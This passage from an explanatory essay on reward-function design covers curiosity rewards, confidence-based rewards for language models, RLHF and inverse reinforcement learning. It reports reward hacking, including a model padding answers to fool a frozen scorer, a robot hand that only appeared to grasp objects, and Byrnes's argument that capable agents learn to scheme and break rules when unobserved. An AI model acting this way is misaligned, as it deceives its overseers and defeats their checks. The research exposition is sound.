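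People also acquire new wants after birth. Rigoli distinguishes innate incentives, such as food and pain, from acquired ones, which start out neutral. In one experiment he discusses, rats learned that a visual cue predicted sugar water. The researchers then made the sugar water unappealing by pairing it with a chemical that caused sickness. The rats still pressed a lever to see the cue, and Rigoli concludes that the cue had become an end in itself. This may be a normal part of animal learning, although Marklund and colleagues treat it as an error in a reward function. Rigoli suggests that the tendency evolved to simplify decisions. He also argues that people learn by imitation to want what they see others pursue.

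If wants can change in this way, it is unclear what a person's "reward function" refers to. In a talk called *Evidentialism about Reward*, de Font-Reaulx (2026) considers two common answers. One is that reward is the innate signal from food or pain, which makes love and science only ways of producing more of that signal. The other is that reward is the achievement of goals people have acquired, which leaves unexplained how they acquired those goals. He proposes that innate signals are evidence about value, much as signals from the eye are evidence about distance. Someone who wants a doughnut and then reads that it has 600 calories can want it less without tasting it. He acknowledges that learning from innate signals fails if they mislead systematically, as sweetness might for someone trying to eat healthily.

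### Human concern for others

Hunger and thirst mainly serve the animal that feels them, but the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes is more interested in the drives that make people care about each other. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, he argues that the human brain has a reward function, located mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, that at least sometimes leads to compassion and respect for norms. If he is right, some reward function can produce an agent that cares about others. Byrnes wants researchers to find out how the human reward function works and whether an AI could have something similar. He allows that there may be no suitable function for an AI.

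Byrnes thinks most AI reward functions lack an important feature of the human one. In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), he calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on externally visible actions or the state of the world. Game scores, software tests and reward models that score a chatbot's answers fit this definition. Reward from a simulated stomach arguably does too, since it depends on what the agent ate and not on what it was thinking. A behaviorist penalty for lying works only when the lie is visible, so it effectively punishes the agent for getting caught. Byrnes predicts that a sufficiently capable agent will learn to break rules whenever it can do so undetected.

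Byrnes argues that human social drives also respond to thoughts. *Reward Function Design* explains the idea with a spider. Evolution could build a detector for a spider in plain view, but not one for the knowledge that a spider is hiding nearby. If only the sight of the spider caused displeasure, a person would feel better after closing their eyes. Byrnes proposes that the brain trains a predictor on cases the innate detector can recognise, and that thoughts resembling those cases then trigger the predictor too.

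Byrnes thinks sympathy develops in a similar way. Innate circuits respond to faces, voices and touch, and a predictor learns from them while another person is present. When nobody is there, the predictor stops learning but keeps responding to thoughts about people. Someone can therefore feel bad about the suffering of aliens they will never meet, even if harming them would bring a reward and nobody would find out. Byrnes says this hypothesis about the brain still needs much more experimental evidence.

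Even if the hypothesis is right, human sympathy is an imperfect model for a designer to copy. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes notes that people can escape the displeasure of another's suffering by helping, but also by looking away or by persuading themselves that the sufferer is an enemy, unimportant or doing fine. These last two responses improve their own reward without helping anyone, which is close to reward hacking. Sympathy can also motivate someone to make people feel better against their will, for example by slipping an antidepressant into someone's drink. Byrnes thinks another drive, the wish for other people's approval, usually prevents this.

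Some researchers doubt that concern for others needs special circuits. Beren Millidge argued in 2023 that empathy arises naturally when a brain learns to predict reward, and did not evolve for its social benefits. Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* that brains easily learn to feel differently about similar things, as people do about tofu and feta. If Millidge is right, the human case is less useful for deciding which reward function to write. Byrnes also accepts that neuroscientists disagree about whether the brain performs reinforcement learning, partly because they define the term differently.

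One objection to Byrnes's prediction about AI is that developers could set traps that tempt an AI to misbehave and penalise it when it does. Byrnes answers that a prisoner punished for failed escapes still wants to leave, and may get better at judging when escape is possible. Another objection is that companies already train chatbots with RLHF without producing agents that plot to escape. He replies that those chatbots get most of their abilities from earlier training on text, and that RLHF gives them little reason to plan far ahead. He is more worried about future systems that get their abilities mainly from reinforcement learning.

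The hardest objection to Byrnes's proposal is that any detector that reads an agent's thoughts for sincere concern will make mistakes, and a capable agent might learn to produce the internal signs of concern without the concern itself. Byrnes partly agrees. He regards a reward for curiosity as non-behaviorist, yet thinks it would make an AI harder to align with human interests. He also admits that he has not explained in detail how his pessimistic argument fails for the human reward function, the example his proposal depends on.

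## Agents rewarded for curiosity or confidence

The bird that hunted for worms found more of them when it also earned reward for actions it had not tried recently. That bonus suited a small grid, where a program can record every action in every square. A robot with a camera almost never receives exactly the same image twice, so everything would count as new in such a record. Researchers have instead rewarded such agents for being surprised. More recently, others have rewarded language models for being sure of their answers, which is nearly the opposite. Neither reward needs a score from the environment or a judgement from a person.

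### Curiosity as prediction error

In 1991 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an agent should learn to predict its surroundings and earn reward where it predicts badly. As the agent revisits a place, its predictions there improve and the reward shrinks, so it can earn more by going somewhere else.

Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, built a version that works on video-game images. They did not want the agent to predict every pixel, because leaves moving in a breeze are unpredictable and the agent could earn reward for ever by watching them. Their agent first reduces each image to a list of 288 numbers, called features. To learn useful features, a neural network practises working out which action the agent took between one image and the next. The leaves give no clue to the action, so the features tend to omit them. A second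 network then predicts the next features from the current ones and the chosen action. The reward is its error:

r_t = (η/2) ‖φ̂(s_{t+1}) − φ(s_{t+1})‖²

Here φ(s_{t+1}) stands for the features of the image that arrives, φ̂(s_{t+1}) for the predicted features, and η for a scaling factor. The double bars and the square mean that the program subtracts one list of features from the other, squares each difference and adds up the results.

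Suppose there are only two features, η is 1, and the agent walks through a doorway for the first time. The network predicts (0.2, 0.5), but the image has features (0.8, 0.1). The squared differences are 0.36 and 0.16, so the reward is half of 0.52, or 0.26. The network then trains on this error. If it predicts (0.7, 0.2) on a later visit, the reward is 0.01.

Pathak and colleagues tested the agent in a nine-room maze from the game Doom, which gave a reward of 1 only for finding a vest. When the agent started 270 steps from the vest, it never learned to reach it from that reward alone, but it succeeded every time with the curiosity reward added. In Super Mario Bros., an agent with only the curiosity reward crossed about 30% of the first level and learned to kill or dodge enemies, possibly because dying kept it in scenes it could already predict. It never got past a pit that takes 15 to 20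 precise key presses to cross. Because it always fell in, it never made the prediction errors on the far side that would have rewarded it for crossing.

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents with curiosity as their only reward in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. The curious agent outscored a randomly acting one in 75% of the Atari games. In Breakout, the longer the agent keeps the ball in play and knocks out bricks, the harder the pattern of remaining bricks becomes to predict, and the score rises as a by-product. When curious agents controlled both sides in Pong, the rallies grew long enough to break the emulator.

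Agents rewarded for curiosity sometimes did worse than agents that played at random. Burda and colleagues think the curious agents' good results are partly due to game designers, who lead players from one new thing to the next. Outside games, novelty may be much less closely tied to success.

### The noisy television

An agent rewarded for bad predictions can keep earning reward from randomness it can never learn to predict. If a screen shows 0 or 1 by coin toss, the best possible prediction is 0.5, and the squared error is 0.25 every time, however long the agent watches. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) separates two kinds of uncertainty that prediction error mixes: epistemic, which more experience can reduce, and aleatoric, which comes from randomness itself.

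The features that Pathak and colleagues used can filter out some noise. When they replaced 40% of each image with white noise, which the agent could not control, it still found the vest every time. But Burda and colleagues put a television in a maze and gave their agent an action that switched it to a random channel. Features that capture the effects of the agent's actions are likely to include what the television shows.

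Without the television, agents rewarded for both curiosity and reaching the goal typically learned to reach it every time. With the television, they learned far more slowly, though some eventually reached the goal consistently when the researchers ran the experiment for long enough.

The problem can also arise without a television in the maze. *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018) reports a similar effect in another simulated maze, where firing was one of the standard actions. The paper's own agent instead earned reward for views that would take many steps to reach from those in its memory. The view after firing is only one step from the view before it, so firing earned nothing extra.

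Schmidhuber had proposed another solution in 1991, which was to reward *learning progress*, the improvement in the agent's predictions. *Boredom-driven curious learning by Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients* (2018) writes it as the prediction error before an update minus the error after it:

reward = L(before) − L(after)

If the agent's prediction error in a new room falls from 10 to 6, then to 4 and 3, the agent earns 4, 2 and 1. It earns nothing for the television, where the error stays at 10, or for a room it already predicts perfectly. The agent is therefore rewarded for going where it can still learn.

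Progress is harder to measure than error, because one update may change a large network's error only slightly and noise can hide the change. Pathak and colleagues wrote in 2017 that nobody knew a computationally feasible way to measure it. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* proposes a method based on learning progress. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) estimates the unavoidable noise instead. In a small grid world, a television made an ordinary curious agent visit far fewer places but hardly affected agents that used this estimate.

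### Rewards from a model's own answers

Training a language model on checked answers requires someone to supply the answers or write the tests. In 2025 several groups tried to avoid that work by calculating the reward from the model's own output.

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, used the model's confidence. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. *Self-certainty* measures how far these probabilities are from an even spread, averaged over all the steps in a solution. For a single step, the formula is:

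KL(U ‖ p) = −(1/|V|) Σ_j log(|V| p_j)

|V| is the size of the vocabulary, p_j is the probability of token j, and U is the even spread. With a vocabulary of four tokens, probabilities of 0.25 each give 0. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.43, and 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 2.08. The formula does not depend on which token is correct. Zhao and colleagues put this score in place of the checker's 1 or 0 in GRPO, the training algorithm described earlier, so the solutions with the highest self-certainty became more likely.

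In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) based the reward on agreement among a model's own answers. The model writes 64 solutions to a question, and the most common final answer becomes the label. A solution earns 1 if it ends in that answer and 0 otherwise. They called the method *test-time reinforcement learning* because they trained the model on the test questions, without the correct answers.

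Zhao and colleagues compared both rewards with checked answers, using Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, and 7,500 maths problems. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Reward | School maths (GSM8K) | Competition maths (MATH500) | Writing code (LiveCodeBench) | Predicting a program's output (CRUXEval-O) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Checked answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
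| Most common answer | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

In maths, both rewards worked almost as well as rewarding checked answers, although neither used an answer key. Self-certainty worked better than checked answers on code, which the training had not covered. Some of the gains probably reflect better presentation. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, went from 0.2% to 71.1% on the school maths problems, but before training it often produced repetitive nonsense when given questions in a chat format. Rewarding its confidence more likely taught it to give a usable answer than to do arithmetic.

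Zuo and colleagues also reported large gains. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a difficult maths competition, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, its score fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. When they trained a smaller model separately on each difficulty level of MATH-500, it gained 45.4 percentage points on the easiest problems and 16.8 on the hardest. They concluded that the method fails when a model doesn't already know enough about the task.

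### When four answers out of five are wrong

*Free Energy-Driven Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Advantage Shaping for Unsupervised Reasoning* (2026) gives an example in which the correct answer is 13 but the most common answer is 4. Suppose a model writes five solutions, four ending in 4 and one in 13. Majority voting gives each wrong solution a reward of 1 and the correct one 0. The average is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so GRPO gives each wrong solution an advantage of +0.5 and the correct one −2. A checker with the answer key would have led to the opposite advantages, −0.5 and +2.

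The error can then reinforce itself. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, calculate how the majority answer's share, p, would change if the model fully optimised the reward in each round:

p_new = p e^{1/β} / (p e^{1/β} + 1 − p)

β sets the penalty for moving away from the current policy. With β = 1, a share of 80% grows to about 92% after one round and 97% after two. In practice a training step goes only part of the way, but in the same direction. The correct answer would gain in exactly the same way if it had started with 80%. He and colleagues call this *sharpening*, because training makes the model's existing preference stronger whether or not it is right.

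Zuo and colleagues have a partial answer to this problem, which they call the "lucky hit". If the five answers are 4, 4, 7, 9 and 21, and the vote wrongly picks 4, the last three solutions are also wrong and still correctly get a 0. When training began on AIME 2024, the vote picked the correct answer for only 37% of questions, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. The 92% figure makes the signal look better than it is, because whenever the vote picks a wrong answer, every solution that earns a 1 is wrong.

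Sharpening also doesn't fully explain the improvement. In one of Zuo and colleagues' tests, the trained model's average accuracy was over 20 percentage points higher than the accuracy of the original model's majority vote. If training only strengthened each majority, accuracy should have stopped at the level of the original vote.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) offer an explanation in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. A model learns from many problems at once, and they all change the same parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Wrong votes on different problems tend to push those parameters in unrelated directions and cancel out, while correct votes push in a shared direction. In the first batch of 256 problems, the majority vote was wrong on 76. Wilson and colleagues estimate that the combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them.

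The researchers tested the idea by reversing some of the rewards computed from correct labels. Reversing about 20% at random left the average direction of the update unchanged. They then reversed the same share by a rule that rewarded short wrong solutions and penalised long correct ones. The cosine between the new direction and the correct one fell to 0.29, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. For the original self-certainty reward, the cosine was 0.90. That reward favours confident solutions on every problem, so its errors partly add up.

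Even so, checking answers against a key eventually worked better than voting. After 20 training steps, the accuracy of the model's majority answer on MATH-500 had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with voting and to 84.5% with the key. Wilson and colleagues expect voting to fail when the model makes the same error on many problems, as with a widespread misconception.

### Rising confidence and falling accuracy

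Longer training runs produced worse results. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with five rewards based on confidence or agreement. With majority voting, the model at first matched or beat one that learned from correct answers, but its accuracy then fell while its reward kept rising. Changing the training settings delayed the decline, but even with the most stable combination, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

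The reward formulas failed in different ways. One multiplied the probabilities of all the tokens in a solution, so the model learned to write very short solutions, since every extra token lowers the product. Two others averaged the model's uncertainty over the tokens, and the model padded its solutions with repeated text that was easy to predict. Models trained with self-certainty or majority voting declined more slowly.

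The model also became overconfident. He and colleagues trained it on 25 maths problems, one at a time, with a confidence reward. In 22 cases, training made the model surer of its preferred answer, even when it was wrong, but did not change whether that answer was correct.

Zhao and colleagues found that a model could exploit a self-certainty reward when a frozen copy of the original model calculated the score. After about 100 updates, the model in training learned to append a second, already solved problem to its answer, which raised its score while its accuracy collapsed. They prevented this by letting the scorer change along with the model, but the remedy does not seem to last in every setting. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that self-certainty training collapsed after about 200 steps even on a model specialised in maths. Majority voting remained stable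 for that model on maths problems, but a general model of the same size deteriorated under both rewards on science questions.

A model's earlier training also affects how much it gains from confidence rewards. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes experiments in which these rewards first improved models and later left them worse than before they were trained with the rewards. Models already trained to follow instructions gained little. This fits the idea of sharpening, since such models may have less unused ability for the reward to bring out.

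These rewards may be safer when the model trains on few problems. In experiments by He and colleagues, training on small sets of problems avoided collapse, even when the model's initial majority answer was wrong on every problem. They think such training changes the model's behaviour only locally. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds an outside check to the vote, so the reward no longer depends only on the model's own answers, and the check can overturn a common wrong answer.

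### Why the user's wishes do not affect these rewards

If the designer of the Doom maze decides that the agent should look for a different room, the reward for reaching the goal changes, but the curiosity reward for any given step stays the same, because it depends only on the images and the agent's predictions. Likewise, with majority voting, correcting the answer key from 4 to 13 would not change the reward for any solution. An agent cannot learn what a person wants from these rewards, because they stay the same whatever the person wants.

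A language model may still have learned a lot from human-written text about what people want. Training on maths with self-certainty as the reward raised Qwen2.5-3B's score on AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow instructions, from 3.7 to 7.1. Rewarding correct answers instead raised it to 6.9. Neither reward contained information about how users want instructions followed, so the training presumably brought out something the model had already learned.

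Rewarding a model for confidence cannot correct what it has learned wrongly. Suppose a model usually answers a grieving user with a list of practical tips. Rewarding its most typical or most confident reply would make such lists more common, even if the user wanted sympathy. Finding out what the user wanted would require feedback from the user or from someone judging on the user's behalf.

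## A backflip taught by comparing video clips

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. The simulator tracked the robot's position and speed but had no measure of a good backflip, so the researchers repeatedly showed a person two short video clips, asked which looked more like a backflip, and built a reward from the person's choices. Earlier researchers had learned rewards from people's rankings in much simpler tasks. The 2017 method worked with deep neural networks, and companies later adapted it to train chatbots.

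OpenAI staff spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, according to a footnote to *Learning from human preferences* (2017). Their formula rewarded backward rotation, and rewarded it more when the robot was higher up. The robot did flip, but much less elegantly than the one that learned from comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time.

### How the loop works

The robot begins by moving at random. The program picks pairs of one- to two-second clips, and a person chooses the better clip, calls a tie or answers "can't tell". The program discards the "can't tell" answers and stores the rest.

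A neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. It takes in what the robot observes and does at each moment and outputs a number. The person's choices specify only which clip's numbers should have the higher total. Meanwhile, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the robot's policy with these numbers as the reward. As the robot improves, it produces new kinds of clips for the person to compare. At first the reward model may only learn to tell a jump from a fall, but later comparisons can teach it to tell a clean landing from a clumsy one.

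The backflip took about 900 comparisons. The robot built up about 70 hours of simulated experience, far more than anyone could have scored moment by moment. To learn more from each answer, Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models on different samples of the data and asked people to compare the pairs of clips on which the models disagreed most, but in some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random. The researchers asked for comparisons instead of scores because people compared clips more consistently than they scored them.

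*Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) presents the method as one that people with no technical experience can use. But the researchers gave the backflip feedback themselves, so that experiment can't show whether a newcomer would have managed it. In other tests, contractors unfamiliar with the algorithm gave most of the feedback, and the researchers hid the task's real reward from the agent. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons gave results nearly as good as training on the real reward. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were mixed. The agent never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, it did better than a standard agent trained on the score, because the raters gave credit for getting closer to the car ahead as well as passing it.

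The person has to keep comparing clips as the agent learns. When the researchers collected all the comparisons for Pong at the start, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so it kept the ball in play endlessly. Leike and colleagues explain that such an agent reaches situations nobody has judged, where the reward model may predict far too much reward. New comparisons let the person mark down the odd behaviour that comes from this reward hacking.

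### The Bradley-Terry model

The reward model produces numbers, but the data contain only choices. To connect them, Christiano and colleagues used a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Let R₁ and R₂ be the predicted rewards for two clips, each added up over the whole clip. The chance that a person prefers the first clip is:

P(first preferred) = e^{R₁} / (e^{R₁} + e^{R₂})

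Suppose the sums are 2 and 1. Then e² is about 7.39 and e¹ about 2.72, so the chance is 7.39 / 10.11, or 73%. Equal sums give 50%, and a gap of 4 gives 98%. Similarly, the gap between two players' chess ratings predicts how likely the stronger one is to win.

Adding 5 to both sums gives 7 and 6, and the chance is still 73%, because both exponentials grow by the same factor. Comparisons can therefore show the differences between rewards but not which reward should count as zero. Christiano and colleagues shifted the predicted rewards so that they averaged zero.

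That is harmless if every attempt lasts equally long. When lengths vary, it can change which behavior is best, as Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) show in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. Suppose a robot gets −1 on every step until it reaches a goal, so it does best to hurry. Adding 2 to every step makes the reward +1. The predicted choices between clips of equal length stay the same, but the robot now does best by never reaching the goal. Christiano and colleagues removed early endings from their tasks because an ending can reveal what the task is, and this also avoided the problem.

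The program fits the reward model by giving it a penalty for each comparison, equal to −ln of the probability the model assigned to the person's choice. If the model predicts 73% for the first clip, the penalty is 0.31 when the person picks that clip and 1.31 when the person picks the other. Training adjusts the network to minimize the average penalty. If 73 out of 100 people prefer the first clip, the average penalty is lowest when the gap between the clips' predicted rewards is about 1. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that one answer in ten is random. This limits the prediction to 95% even when the gap is very large, so one careless answer distorts the model less.

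### From the robot to chatbots

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, describe the standard version of RLHF for language models. Developers first train the model on examples of good answers, then fit a reward model to people's comparisons of replies to the same prompt. Reinforcement learning makes replies with high predicted reward more likely, with a penalty for moving away from the earlier model. For a single reply y to a prompt x, training maximises the average of:

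r(x, y) − α log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Here r is the predicted reward, π is the probability that the new model gives the reply, π_ref is the probability under the earlier model, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the earlier model gave two replies equally often, and their rewards are 2 and 1. The best new model gives the higher-scoring reply 73% of the time with α = 1, and more than 99.99% of the time with α = 0.1. A strong penalty limits both the harm when the reward model is wrong and the benefit when it is right. A later method, direct preference optimisation, uses the same relation between rewards and probabilities to train the new model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

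### Judging by appearances

A rater can only judge what the clip shows. When OpenAI used comparisons to train a robot hand to grasp objects, the hand learned to move between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp the object. The raters approved, so the reward model learned to reward this behavior. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the raters judge depth.

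This worked because the staff had noticed the trick and knew what the raters were missing. But video doesn't show everything. The usual rewards for the simulated robots included a penalty for large forces at the joints, which Christiano and colleagues removed because people can't see those forces in a clip. A rater would have no reason to mark down a graceful movement that would strain a real motor.

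A more general remedy is to give the judge extra information. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a game in which a van makes deliveries on a grid. When the screen showed the total reward of each path, people's choices followed those totals more closely, although nobody had told them to use the numbers. But the researchers could display the totals only because they had written the true reward themselves. In 2026, the Qwen Team applied a similar idea without knowing the true reward, using a monitor that read the full record of each attempt by a coding agent.

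Neither approach helps a rater much in judging a confident explanation of an unfamiliar subject. Kim and colleagues list teaching, customer service and safety-critical decisions among the areas where reliable automatic checks are difficult or impossible to specify. Developers in those areas still depend on what looks right to a person.

### Good decisions and good results

The standard method of learning from comparisons assumes that people count only the rewards inside each clip. Knox and colleagues doubt this. They imagine one clip of a car speeding towards a brick wall, which ends just before the crash, and another of a car that escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward, because the scrape lowers the reward and the crash hasn't happened yet, but most people would probably prefer the second.

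Knox and colleagues propose that people judge by *regret*, which measures how far the decisions in a clip fall short of the best available ones. When actions have predictable results, the formula is:

regret = V*(start) − [rewards in the clip + V*(end)]

V* is the highest return the agent could get from a given state. Suppose every step gives a reward of −1 and a robot starts five steps from its goal, so V*(start) is −5. In one clip, it takes two steps towards the goal. Its rewards sum to −2 and it ends three steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. In another clip, it takes two steps away from the goal. Its rewards again sum to −2, but it ends seven steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Because the summed rewards are equal, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts a 50% split when we use them. If we use negative regret instead, it predicts that 98% of people will prefer the first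 clip.

To test the idea, Knox and colleagues collected 1,812 choices from 50 people in the delivery game. They had taught the players the game's rewards, so they could calculate what each theory predicted. The average penalty was 0.62 for summed rewards and 0.57 for regret, while guessing would score 0.69. This means the two theories gave people's actual choices probabilities of roughly 54% and 57%. Regret described the choices better, but neither theory predicted individual choices well. Both led to near-optimal driving when there were plenty of comparisons, but regret did so more often when there were fewer.

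The contractors in 2017 had instructions to judge only the events they saw and to ignore how the agent had got into its situation. Following these instructions meant choosing as the formula assumed, so the results from the delivery game may not apply to them.

One remedy is to change the formula, as Kim and colleagues did for language models with regret-based preference optimisation. They argue that someone judging half-finished reasoning imagines how it will continue and what the writer could have done instead. Their formula compares each step with the best option available, but accounts for how the model that wrote the step would have continued. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) had already distinguished a model's own continuation from the best one, because an earlier version of the regret model assumed the best choices after each step. Kim and colleagues report consistent gains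 on mathematical reasoning and on datasets of human preferences.

Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, object to the assumption of perfect play for a different reason. They describe a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver, but the trained car may not drive perfectly. Suppose arriving by the cliff road is worth 1, falling off is worth −1, and the safe road is worth 0. If the car will fall 60% of the time, the cliff road is worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 on average, less than the safe road. A rater who overestimates the car will choose the cliff road, and training will make the car more likely to take it. In a study with human raters, changing their beliefs about the agent's abilities changed their choices. Dandekar and colleagues conclude that raters should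 have an accurate idea of what the agent will be able to do after training, which is hard to know in advance.

Another remedy is to teach raters to choose the way the formula assumes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained one small group to judge by summed rewards and another by regret, and each group's choices moved towards the rule it had learned. The regret group's choices also produced better learned rewards, but the other group's did not. Training in regret had no measurable effect when people learned the rule in one game and then rated another, possibly because learning a rule and a new game together had tired them. Rewording the question helped in some settings but not others.

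Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that most RLHF for chatbots treats a whole reply as one step, which largely removes the difference between summed reward and regret. The difference would matter more for training on long conversations or tasks with many actions, which they think is not yet common. Kim and colleagues think the difference is already a problem because developers already use judgements of individual reasoning steps.

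### When raters want different things

Even raters who see everything and choose carefully may disagree because they want different things. The reward model's input includes the prompt and the reply but usually not who made the choice, so it gives each reply a single score for everyone. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information *hidden context*. They prove that, with unlimited data in which every pair of replies is equally common, fitting the Bradley-Terry model ranks replies by their *Borda count*, a rule from voting theory. A reply's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins against the alternatives.

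Suppose people are rating a chatbot's replies to someone who has shared a poem. The replies are a frank critique, a mixture of praise and criticism, and pure praise. Sixty per cent of raters like the frank reply best, then the mixed one, then the praise. The other 40% like the mixed reply best, then the praise, then the frank one. The replies win these shares of their comparisons:

| Reply | Against frank | Against mixed | Against praise | Average |
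|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Mixed | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Praise | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

If we fit the Bradley-Terry model to these figures, the mixed reply gets the highest reward. The model predicts that 58% of people prefer it to the frank reply, but only 40% of the raters do. A chatbot trained on this reward would learn to give the mixed reply instead of the frank one that most raters prefer.

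One could defend this result as a compromise, since everyone ranks the mixed reply first or second, but it depends on including pure praise, which nobody likes best. If developers left pure praise out of the comparisons, the frank reply would win with 60%. Raters could also exploit this dependence by misreporting their preferences. If everyone in the larger group claimed to prefer pure praise to the mixed reply, the mixed reply's average would fall to 40%, and the frank one would win. Even now, raters may not always report their own tastes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments by Treiman and colleagues in which people changed their answers when they thought they were shaping a learning system, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm.

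Comparisons also don't show how strongly people prefer one option. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for students from low-income families. Suppose each richer student loses 1 point of benefit from reading about it, while each poorer student gains 10. If 80% of users are richer, mentioning the grant gives an average benefit of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points, but it loses 80% of the comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone. They also warn that giving more weight to strong preferences could be dangerous if a minority's extreme preferences were harmful.

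Their remedy, *distributional preference learning*, gives each reply a range of possible scores instead of one. A wide range suggests that raters disagree for reasons the data do not record. They tested it on data in which some raters had chosen the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one, without telling the reward model which criterion each rater had used. They then gave the model pairs of replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply above the safe one in 25.1% of cases. One version of the new method did so in 13.4% of cases when it judged each reply by the low end of its range, and in 32.1% when it did not. Using the low end, it picked the more helpful reply to harmless prompts 66.2% of the time, against 68.2% for the ordinary model. These figures describe the reward models'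 scores, not the behaviour of a chatbot trained on them.

A range of scores can show developers that raters disagree about frankness, but the developers still have to decide what the chatbot should say about the poem. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite more recent work on how the disagreement arises. Buyl and colleagues found in 2025 that raters have a lot of freedom in interpreting principles such as helpfulness and often apply them differently. D'Alonzo and colleagues argued in 2026 that collecting preferences is a form of survey design. On that view, a rater's choice is an answer to a particular question on a particular screen, and a different question might have produced a different reward.

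## Inferring goals from the behaviour of people who make mistakes

A person had to answer hundreds of questions to teach the backflip. But people also reveal what they want through their actions, without being asked. *Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to recover a reward function from those actions. It looks for a reward that makes a given policy optimal, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning is given the reward and looks for the best policy. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described the full set of reward functions that make a given policy optimal and derived three algorithms.

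### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

Suppose the reward depends only on the current state. A policy is then optimal if the action it chooses in each state leads, on average, to states at least as valuable as any other action would. Oh, in the lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives this condition, which we can write for a chosen action a* and any alternative a as:

Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a*) V(s′) ≥ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

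P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a leads from state s to state s′, and V(s′) is the return the agent can expect from s′ onwards. If every reward is zero, every V is zero too, and the condition becomes 0 ≥ 0, so a zero reward is consistent with any behaviour.

Even among more sensible rewards, several can fit the same behaviour. Suppose a woman walks through a park to a bakery every morning. She may want the bread, enjoy the park or dislike the main road, and each predicts the same walk. *Lecture 23 Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, from the Indian Institute of Science, explains that researchers often add a second requirement to force a unique answer. Maximum-margin methods, for example, choose the reward under which the observed behaviour outscores the alternatives by the widest margin. This rules out the zero reward, but the woman's real reward need not be the one with the widest margin.

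The ambiguity doesn't matter if the robot only has to repeat her walk, but it does if the park closes, because the robot then has to choose between fetching bread by the main road and looking for another park.

### What different kinds of data can settle

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which rewards stay indistinguishable even with unlimited data. They treat a data source as a function f that turns the true reward into observations, so no amount of data from that source can distinguish two rewards R₁ and R₂ if f(R₁) = f(R₂). If the designer wants to calculate something from the reward, such as the best policy, and g is the function that gives it, the data are good enough when f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

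Their rewards, written R(s, a, s′), can depend on the state, the action and the next state. Three ways of changing such a reward are important here:

- *Potential-based shaping*, familiar from the boat race: R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is the potential.
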